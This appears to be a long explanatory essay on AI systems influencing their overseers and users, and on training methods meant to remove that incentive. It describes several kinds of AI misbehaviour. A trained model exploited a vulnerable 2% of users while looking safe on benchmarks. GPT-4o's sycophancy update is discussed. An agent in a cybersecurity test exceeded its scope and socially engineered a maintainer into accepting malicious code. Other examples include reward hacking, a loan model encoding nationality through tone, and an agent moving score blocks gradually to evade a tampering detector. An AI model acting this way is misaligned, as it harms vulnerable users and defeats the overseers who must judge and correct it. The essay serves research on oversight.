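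At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share of such users in the therapy conversations to as little as 2%. They described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not explicitly call the users gullible. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

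Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Training on user feedback often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

The researchers tried two remedies, and both partly backfired. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Filtering also let borderline conversations through, and in some settings the model learned clearly harmful behaviour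 from these alone.

Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of any intention, but it could reassure an overseer who reads it.

The researchers set up simulated users to reward these replies, so the experiment cannot show how many real users would do so. It does show that a model trained with a simple method will learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, even if it almost never behaved this way before training. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The models did not need to plan far ahead to learn this behavior. Training over conversations of up to ten steps caused no more harm than training over one or two, although the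 researchers attributed this to their method being unstable on longer conversations.

### Thumbs-up data in deployed chatbots

Companies use this kind of feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta improved the models over 15 versions, with the explicit goal of increasing engagement. In seven-day tests on users after the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth.

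Meta's team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, react with a thumbs-up or give other signals. They found these signals noisy and relied mainly on preferences from trained annotators. They used only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues write that using such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open problem. Selecting examples has a weaker effect than reinforcement learning, but it still favours whatever earns a thumbs-up, as the analysis by Shapira and colleagues implies.

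OpenAI used feedback from users more directly in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of each change. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

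The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations that could block a release tested for sycophancy. In a small trial, users also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

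User approval had counted both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it. If training teaches a model to please users at the expense of accuracy, the model will do well in a trial that measures how pleased users are, so the trial is not an independent check. The testers had vague impressions, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so they had some chance of noticing problems the ratings did not show.

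OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the full release, from early usage, feedback and internal signals. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. The episode is the best-documented case of user approval helping to make a deployed chatbot worse. The problem was fairly easy to notice because the flattery was obvious to people other than the users receiving it. A model that misbehaved only with a vulnerable 2% of users might have stayed in use much longer.

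### What Claude's users approved

Large samples of real conversations can show whether users approve of influence that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards.

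Anthropic reports that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At Anthropic's illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

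Claude seldom pushed people towards a view of its own. False beliefs typically began with a theory the user proposed, such as that colleagues were spying on them. Claude emphatically confirmed the theory, and the user built on the answer. Users also asked for moral verdicts on their partners, or for messages they could send word for word. Because users played this active part, Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough.

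The researchers analysed 563,612 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher approval rate than that.

The pattern changed when users showed signs of having been affected. Approval fell well below the baseline when the conversation suggested that a user had made a value judgment or taken an action that was not really their own, but stayed above it when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. This difference is partly due to how the signs were defined, because the signs of a distorted action included the user expressing regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. Another plausible reason is that someone who sends a message ending a relationship can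 see the consequences, whereas someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it. Ratings can therefore expose some harmful influence after the fact, but they are least useful when the influence has changed what the overseer believes.

The higher approval is only a correlation. People choose which conversations to rate, a rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. Timing may also explain part of the difference. Monthly approval was 73–77% up to January 2025 and 81–84% from March onwards, while potentially disempowering conversations also became more common, especially from June. Pooling the months would therefore make those conversations look better liked even if users rated them no differently from others. The researchers found the same pattern across subject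 areas, so a shift from coding to personal topics cannot be the whole explanation.

AI models also classified the conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one on a four-level scale, and its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This agreement is close enough to show broad patterns, but the exact rates remain uncertain.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. This one was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could be disempowering, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such a reply. They generated 32 replies for each conversation and checked whether the preference model's top choice was more often disempowering when it chose from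 larger groups, as it should be if the model favoured such replies.

The rate hardly changed. What Shapira and colleagues call the reward gap was close to zero, so training on this signal alone would probably leave the behaviour about as common as before. The prompts were artificial, and the AI model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could hide a small effect. Still, the preference model did not favour disempowering replies as strongly as users' raw ratings would suggest. It did not penalise them either, so it would do little to offset the effect of thumbs-up data if a developer added that data to the reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

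## Experts who adopt an AI agent's view while supervising it

Experts who supervise AI agents, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a relationship, have been trained to judge the answers they get, and human oversight of professional work relies on that training. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure, how to read ambiguous evidence and what to recommend. The paper reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption.

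### Five decisions and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. According to the German trade publication KIberblick (*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026), each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Using data on a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members an advisory programme, they had to estimate the programme's effect and recommend whether to roll it out or discontinue it.

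The analysis required four decisions before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options for all five.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Compare levels, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
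| Farms covered | The cooperative's full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the two options can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the programme raised yield per hectare by 10%, but farmers spent 20% more to achieve this. Yield per unit of cost then fell by about 8%, so an analyst using that measure would call the programme a failure, while one using yield per hectare would call it a success.

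A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned view, and KIberblick reports that none of them guessed.

The coin flip makes the agent's influence measurable even though no decision has a right answer. Let a be the share of participants who choose option A when the agent favours A, and b the share who choose A when it favours B. The effect of the agent's lean is a − b. If the two groups are the same size, the share of participants who follow the lean is (1 + a − b) / 2, which is 50% when the agent has no influence.

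### What the analysts chose

Participants followed the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, an effect of 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option merely because the agent opposed it, about 72% of the decisions would have been different had the coin landed the other way. The remaining 28% did not depend on the agent, and half of those matched its lean by chance.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four estimates. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the lean made no difference.

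| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on an analytical decision | +53 points | below 0.001 |

Even participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side. These disagreements were fairly uncommon. On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view first, when many participants had probably not formed one. KIberblick reports that on 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

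The agent's opinion on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 points, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero. Each participant made only one recommendation, so with about 25 people on each side of the coin flip, 17 points is roughly four people. But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on those four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This result needs to be replicated, because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations and an unplanned analysis of 50 people can partly fit noise. Still, an indirect effect is plausible, since an analyst who has accepted the agent's measure, method, sample and weighting has little left to decide.

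This matters for where an organisation puts its human check. If an overseer has a 0.86 probability of following the agent's lean on each of four independent decisions, the chance that all four match the agent's preferences is 0.86⁴, or about 55%, compared with about 6% for coin flips. Someone carefully reviewing the final recommendation would take those four choices as given.

### How much weight the trial can bear

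Fifty people is a small sample, but a 72-point effect is far too large to be due to chance. A more serious concern is that other experts may not behave the same way on other work. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The cooperative was fictional and its data synthetic, so nobody's harvest or reputation depended on the answer. People may reasonably put less effort into choosing between two defensible options when the choice has no real consequences.

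Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it. This is a greater concern for the borderline estimates than for the main one, which would be large under almost any sensible analysis.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the researchers work there, and the third belonged to its fellowship programme. The result is unflattering to the company, so a bias in its favour is less likely, but the same team chose the task and wrote the agent's instructions. A replication by outside researchers using another company's agent would be more useful than a larger sample from the same team.

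The trial's agents were instructed to take a side, which agents normally are not. But in a separate check where the agent was not assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, which shows a consistent preference. Without instructions, an agent might argue for its preference less insistently than the trial's agents did. If it is even slightly persuasive, analysts in different organisations who use the same model will tend to make the same choices, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Herdagdelen and colleagues worry about this happening in research meant to keep AI safe.

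Following the agent may have been sensible, since it had worked through the data, both options were acceptable, and colleagues defer to each other on such matters every day. The trial cannot rule this out, because it cannot distinguish people who were persuaded from people who went along. But an employer who asks an expert to supervise an agent is paying for a second judgment, and does not get one if the agent's judgment largely determines the expert's, even if the agent's judgment is good.

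### Competent in both conditions

In Meier and D'Sa's terms for brain stimulation, the agent had a supra-threshold effect, meaning that it changed what the analysts decided but left them able to decide. They remembered most of their decisions accurately and could give respectable reasons for them. They would have passed a test of competence whichever way the coin had landed, much as Ruth had legal capacity with her stimulator on or off.

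Most research on people's reliance on AI measures how often they accept wrong advice or reject right advice. This requires a known right answer, as does the false approval rate. Here every option was defensible, so an analyst could let the agent settle the analysis and still have a false approval rate of zero, and a reviewer looking for errors would find none.

Asking the analysts wouldn't help much either. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, so they couldn't be identified by their confidence.

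People asked to justify a method give reasons for it and don't normally say where they first heard those reasons, so participants' not mentioning the agent is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it may seem. The ownership ratings were about the recommendation, which the agent directly influenced least, so some participants may have been right to call it theirs.

But even a fully honest and observant analyst would have trouble answering, because she would need to know what she would have chosen had the agent argued for the other side, and she experiences only one of the two conversations. An analyst who always preferred difference-in-differences and one who adopted it from the agent can end the hour with the same choice, reasons and confidence. Researchers can detect the influence by comparing groups, as the trial did after assigning leans at random.

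Expertise can make people less reliable at reporting what influenced their judgment. The neuroscience publication The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced both groups' valuations to the same degree. The students admitted this, while the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their professional judgment. In another study, of 50 professional mammogram readers, the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with computer-aided detection than without it.

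The effect of the manipulated prices is an example of anchoring, the tendency for a first suggestion to pull later judgments towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Unlike a listed price, an AI agent also supplies the arguments that the expert later uses to defend the result.

### Persuasion by AI compared with expert persuaders

The trial's agent argued honestly, as one part of a practical task. Other research, much of it from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has examined how persuasive AI can be when persuasion is the whole task. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of work covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. Most of the participants took part in three earlier experiments, in which AISI tested 19 models on over 700 political issues.

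In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. No participant was told whether their partner was an AI or a human.

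| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in attitude compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | about 13 points |

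The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the second experiment they received about eight more hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

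The AI's lead came largely from how much it wrote. Debaters took around a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

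The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. This is the most worrying result in the paper for an overseer, because she would rely on that feeling to judge whether a report had informed her.

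The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over

Researchers disagree about how well such results predict what happens outside a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues set out arguments on both sides. Sceptics can point out that the participants signed up for the conversation and were paid to stay in it. Most people would not talk to a political chatbot for 14 minutes. Access to an audience may matter more than skill at persuasion, because how often people see a message varies much more than how persuasive each message is. The social media experiments described earlier fit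 this view, since changing people's feeds shifted their political attitudes only slightly or not at all.

The persuasive effects also faded, which supports the sceptics. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

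Those who expect the results to carry over can reply that a 1.9-point effect after one short chat still counts, and that it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The donations were small but involved real money. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so the effects might accumulate, though nobody has yet shown that they do. Studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

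Both sides are mainly arguing about voters and consumers, but an overseer's situation is closer to that of a participant in a laboratory study. She cannot scroll past the system's messages, because reading them is her job. She gives them sustained attention, often for much longer than 14 minutes, and comes back the next day. Persuasion fades over months, but that gives her little protection if she approves an action within minutes of reading the case for it. She also routinely faces a large volume of text, because an agent can write far more than she can check.

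She also has protections that the participants lacked. She may know the subject well, and she can often run the code or open the source instead of relying on the agent's description. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Most agents are also not instructed to persuade anyone. The experiments therefore match her exposure to the AI more closely than her ability to check it, and the effect on her could be smaller or larger than 13 points. The 72 points in the Anthropic trial measure the share of people choosing an option, so they can't be compared with the attitude ratings. But the experts in that trial had the data in front of them, and this did not make them independent of the agent.

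An agent may also start persuading its overseer without being told to. AISI reports that in its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted scope. It used social engineering (deception and pressure) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer was the human check on what entered the project. This is much closer to deliberate influence than anything in the Anthropic trial, because the model needed one person's approval and chose its messages to get it.

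### How checking wears down

An overseer could avoid being persuaded if she did not read the agent's output closely, but then she would not be checking it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI agents pushes people to read less closely. One cause is that an agent produces written reasoning, plans, calls to software tools and exchanges with other agents, as well as a final result, faster than anyone can review them. Some of this record may also be wrong, because agents sometimes make up tools or misreport what a tool returned.

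Overseers cope by taking shortcuts. In a study of experienced developers that Mitchell and colleagues cite, participants treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time and often give the right answer, but training on approval can exploit them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, programs passed evaluators' own simple tests but failed the full set.

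Psychologists distinguish fast, habitual judgment from slow, deliberate reasoning. People tend to use the fast kind for routine decisions and do not easily switch to the slow kind mid-task. This is a problem when supervising an agent, because a long run of harmless requests may precede the one that deletes a file or makes data public. The irony of automation that Bainbridge described also applies here. In one form of it, called the out-of-the-loop problem, the operator stops following what the system is doing and cannot quickly take over. Developers have similarly described feeling distant from code they are supposed to review and struggling to fix even simple faults in it.

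Skills may fade more slowly than attention, but they are harder to restore. People who use an AI system get less practice looking for evidence and weighing rival explanations. Those who learn a job while using an agent may never acquire the knowledge needed to correct it. Experts are most vulnerable just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. The analysts in the Anthropic trial were in a similar position because they were familiar with the method but not the subject.

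The evidence for a decline over time is weaker than the evidence for immediate deference. Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position, drawing on studies of aviation, medicine, essay writing and programming, and on developers' own reports. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They rightly call this initial evidence, and it is weak evidence about whether those people would miss an agent's mistake. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months, plant known faults in the agent's work and record how many they approve. The closest evidence is the measured loss of skill among clinicians who used AI to look for tumours, but they were looking for one kind of thing, while an agent's overseer has to follow a whole chain of actions.

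The analysts in the Anthropic trial deferred to the agent within an hour, too soon for fatigue from months of routine to be the cause. Rest and rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend against fatigue, would therefore not have made the analysts' choices independent of the agent's. More approval prompts would not have made them independent either, and over a longer period would add to the fatigue.

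## Training methods that remove the reward for influencing overseers

Rest, rotation and extra approval prompts are meant to change how the overseer works. A developer can instead change the training so that a system no longer scores higher for influencing the overseer. The overseer is still as easy to influence as before, but training no longer selects for behaviour that influences her.

Researchers have proposed three main ways to remove the reward for influencing overseers. In decoupled approval, the overseer evaluates a different action from the one the system took. MONA rewards each step according to the overseer's forecast of its value, regardless of what happens later. Path-specific objectives exclude any reward the system gains by changing the overseer's state. Each method has worked in simple simulations, but none solves the case where a single answer persuades the overseer.

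### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. A system trained on his answers may learn to make him easier to satisfy. The paper calls this tampering, which includes any interference with the process that produces feedback, whether the system alters a person's preferences or a stored score.

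The method relies on approval, a score the overseer gives an action based on all the consequences she expects. Because this score already accounts for later consequences, the system only has to pick the action with the highest approval now. But if an action inflates the overseer's scores and she scores it afterward, the system is rewarded for inflating them.

One solution would be to describe every action to the overseer and wait for her score before carrying it out. That would take a lot of her time, so decoupled approval separates the action from the score in another way. In each state s, the algorithm:

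1. draws an action a from its policy π and carries it out;
2. independently draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy;
3. asks the overseer to score k, and receives a score d, which the effects of a may have corrupted;
4. updates the policy's parameters θ using the score for k alone.

The update is

θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

where α sets the size of the change and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely.

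An earlier example shows why this helps. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once the system has influenced her, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Suppose the policy picks each action half the time.

| | Score if she judges the action just taken | Average score if she judges an independent query |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 5 | 15 |
| Influence | 20 | 10 |

The system learns to influence her under ordinary feedback and learns not to under decoupled feedback. The 5-point gap in the last column is her original preference, which stays the same however often the system influences her.

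The method works only if the corruption adds the same amount to every score she might give. The corrupted score is then d = δ(s, k) + c, where δ is her true approval and c can depend on what the system did but not on the query k. In that case c has no effect on the average update, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one, so a bonus shared by every query cannot make all of them more likely.

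This assumption fails for Bob, the user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The content that converts him lowers his score for inaction from 10 to −100 and raises his score for the content from −100 to 100. If the system shows him the content with probability p, his average scores are 10 − 110p for inaction and −100 + 200p for the content, so the content scores higher once p passes about 35%. The system therefore learns to convert Bob if it starts above that point and to leave him alone if it starts below it.

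Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the score specifically for queries about itself. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough. The arithmetic for Bob supports this suspicion, although a developer would not normally know the threshold.

The method was tested in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded score ever differed from the true one by more than 10 points.

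| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (update rule above) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (update rule above) | 6% | 13.7 |
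| Ordinary, with scores the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling reduced tampering, but most of the improvement came from using approval. With Q-learning, approval without decoupling cut tampering from 78% to 26%. The approval was also unusually good, because it came from a network trained on the game's true rewards. A human overseer would have to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took, which is harder than judging one she can observe.

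The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes, although the detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it. The main advantage of decoupled approval over a penalty is that it does not depend on anyone recognising tampering.

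### MONA: forecasts instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses systems that take several steps to set up a reward. It distinguishes single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, where the high reward requires at least two steps in combination.

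Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise the immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later:

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …]

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval)

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the system's prospects, made without seeing the action's outcome. Later steps still earn rewards, but training does not pass those rewards back to earlier steps.

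Suppose an agent can begin a project with useful work or with a memo that contributes nothing but makes the overseer trust the agent. She scores the useful work at 1 and the memo at 0. She would normally score the agent's final report at 2, but after the memo she scores it at 5. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the memo, with a total of 5, over the useful work, with a total of 3. MONA favours the work because it judges the first step only by that step's own score. The overseer only has to see that the memo is useless, even if she does not recognise it as manipulation. If she mistook it for good planning, MONA would reward it too.

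The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three simulated tasks, giving both the same feedback:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to get past its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
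- An agent in a small grid game could block a camera and get paid twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the team's published data that ordinary training produced a hacking rate of 91.5% and MONA a rate of zero.

The loan task most resembles influence on an overseer, because what the model writes in one step shapes a judgment in the next. It also shows that the protection can easily be lost. In one variant, the researchers replaced the forecast with a real outcome. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and rewarded the summary if the copy decided correctly. The hacking came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy.

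MONA therefore depends on an overseer who judges in advance whether a plan looks good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe a range of ways to form that judgment. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. She could also estimate how useful the action will be if the system continues the task, which allows plans she could not carry out. A prediction market would give better forecasts, but its traders might foresee that a hidden trick will work and value the action more highly without telling her why. At the other extreme, she rewards the action based on its observed outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

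The drawback is that the system won't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Training with MONA would probably have discouraged that move. In theory, a system trained this way can still surpass a human expert. If the forecasts of how well the expert would do from each position are correct, the system's measured performance will be at least as good as the expert's. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could still find and fix reward hacking as it appeared.

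MONA's performance with imperfect forecasts is also uncertain. The original team added random noise to the forecasts in the grid game and found that the agent could still do well without hacking if it planned a few steps ahead. Heath instead used forecasts from simple learned models. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal forecasts.

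This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most used a single random seed. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. One of the learned models also had to predict which actions belonged to a hack, so someone had to know what the hack looked like, and much of MONA's appeal is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

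### Path-specific objectives

Sebastian Farquhar had worked on a more general approach three years earlier. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into an ordinary part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what it ought to be and if deliberate action could easily harm it. The paper gives political beliefs as an example, and an overseer's standards would also qualify.

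They draw a causal diagram in which an action can lead to reward by two kinds of route:

action → S → reward

action → Z → reward

For training purposes, the method removes the arrows through which the system's actions affect Z, including indirect ones that pass through S. It then scores an action a by

U(a, Z under ā)

This is the total reward if the system takes action a while the delicate part, Z, develops as it would have under some default action ā. Ordinary training uses the value Z actually takes under a.

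In the paper's example, a robot is fetching an ice cream. A long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would earn 10, but a man is standing on it. The robot can push him into the river, which earns nothing in itself. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push him and take the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the man were still on the path whatever the robot does, so pushing him gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

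An AI system trained like this would gain nothing by making an overseer gullible, but it could still exploit one who already was. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, 2% of users were vulnerable from the start, so protecting their state from influence would not have removed the reward for exploiting them.

Developers also have to estimate what Z would have been. They can simulate a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how people usually change, or freeze Z at its current value. If the default policy is inaction, the first option closely resembles the natural shifts objective. Freezing is the simplest option, but it has to cover everything that Z affects. Freezing only the preferences used for scoring amounts to initial reward, which can still give the system a reason to change the overseer. Over more than one step, developers cannot establish the path-specific effect from experiments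 alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change.

A perfect estimate would stop the system from aiming to change the overseer, but the system could still change her as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrated this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

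The method is therefore safe only if Z is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when knocked about. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves amid competing influences. The later experiment on X, in which the algorithm moved users' views, gives some reason to doubt this. Professional skill seems even less stable, since people can lose it by practising less.

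Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat decoupled approval as a special case of their method, one in which the default is a second sample from the system's own policy.

### A single persuasive answer

Suppose a rater reads one answer and gives one verdict, and that she approves a plain, correct answer 60% of the time and a wrong but persuasive one 70% of the time. All three methods fail here because the persuasion and the verdict happen in the same step.

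Under decoupled approval, she scores an answer other than the one the system delivered. But she has to read an answer to score it, and reading it persuades her. The persuasive answer gets its 70% whichever answer the system delivered, so it is self-aggrandizing in the sense used above. Collecting her score before the system acts does not help either, because in this case the proposal itself influences her.

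MONA has no later reward to cut off in this case. It reinforces the persuasive answer because 70% is higher than 60%, as ordinary training would. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, and their theorem about its incentives confirms this. The system loses any incentive to control later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. RLHF on single replies already ignores later rewards, so switching to MONA would change little.

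A path-specific objective would remove the reward for persuading the rater, but it would also remove the reward for informing her, because a correct answer also earns approval by changing what she believes. If training scores each answer as if she had the beliefs she would have held without it, every answer gets the same score and the system has nothing to learn from.

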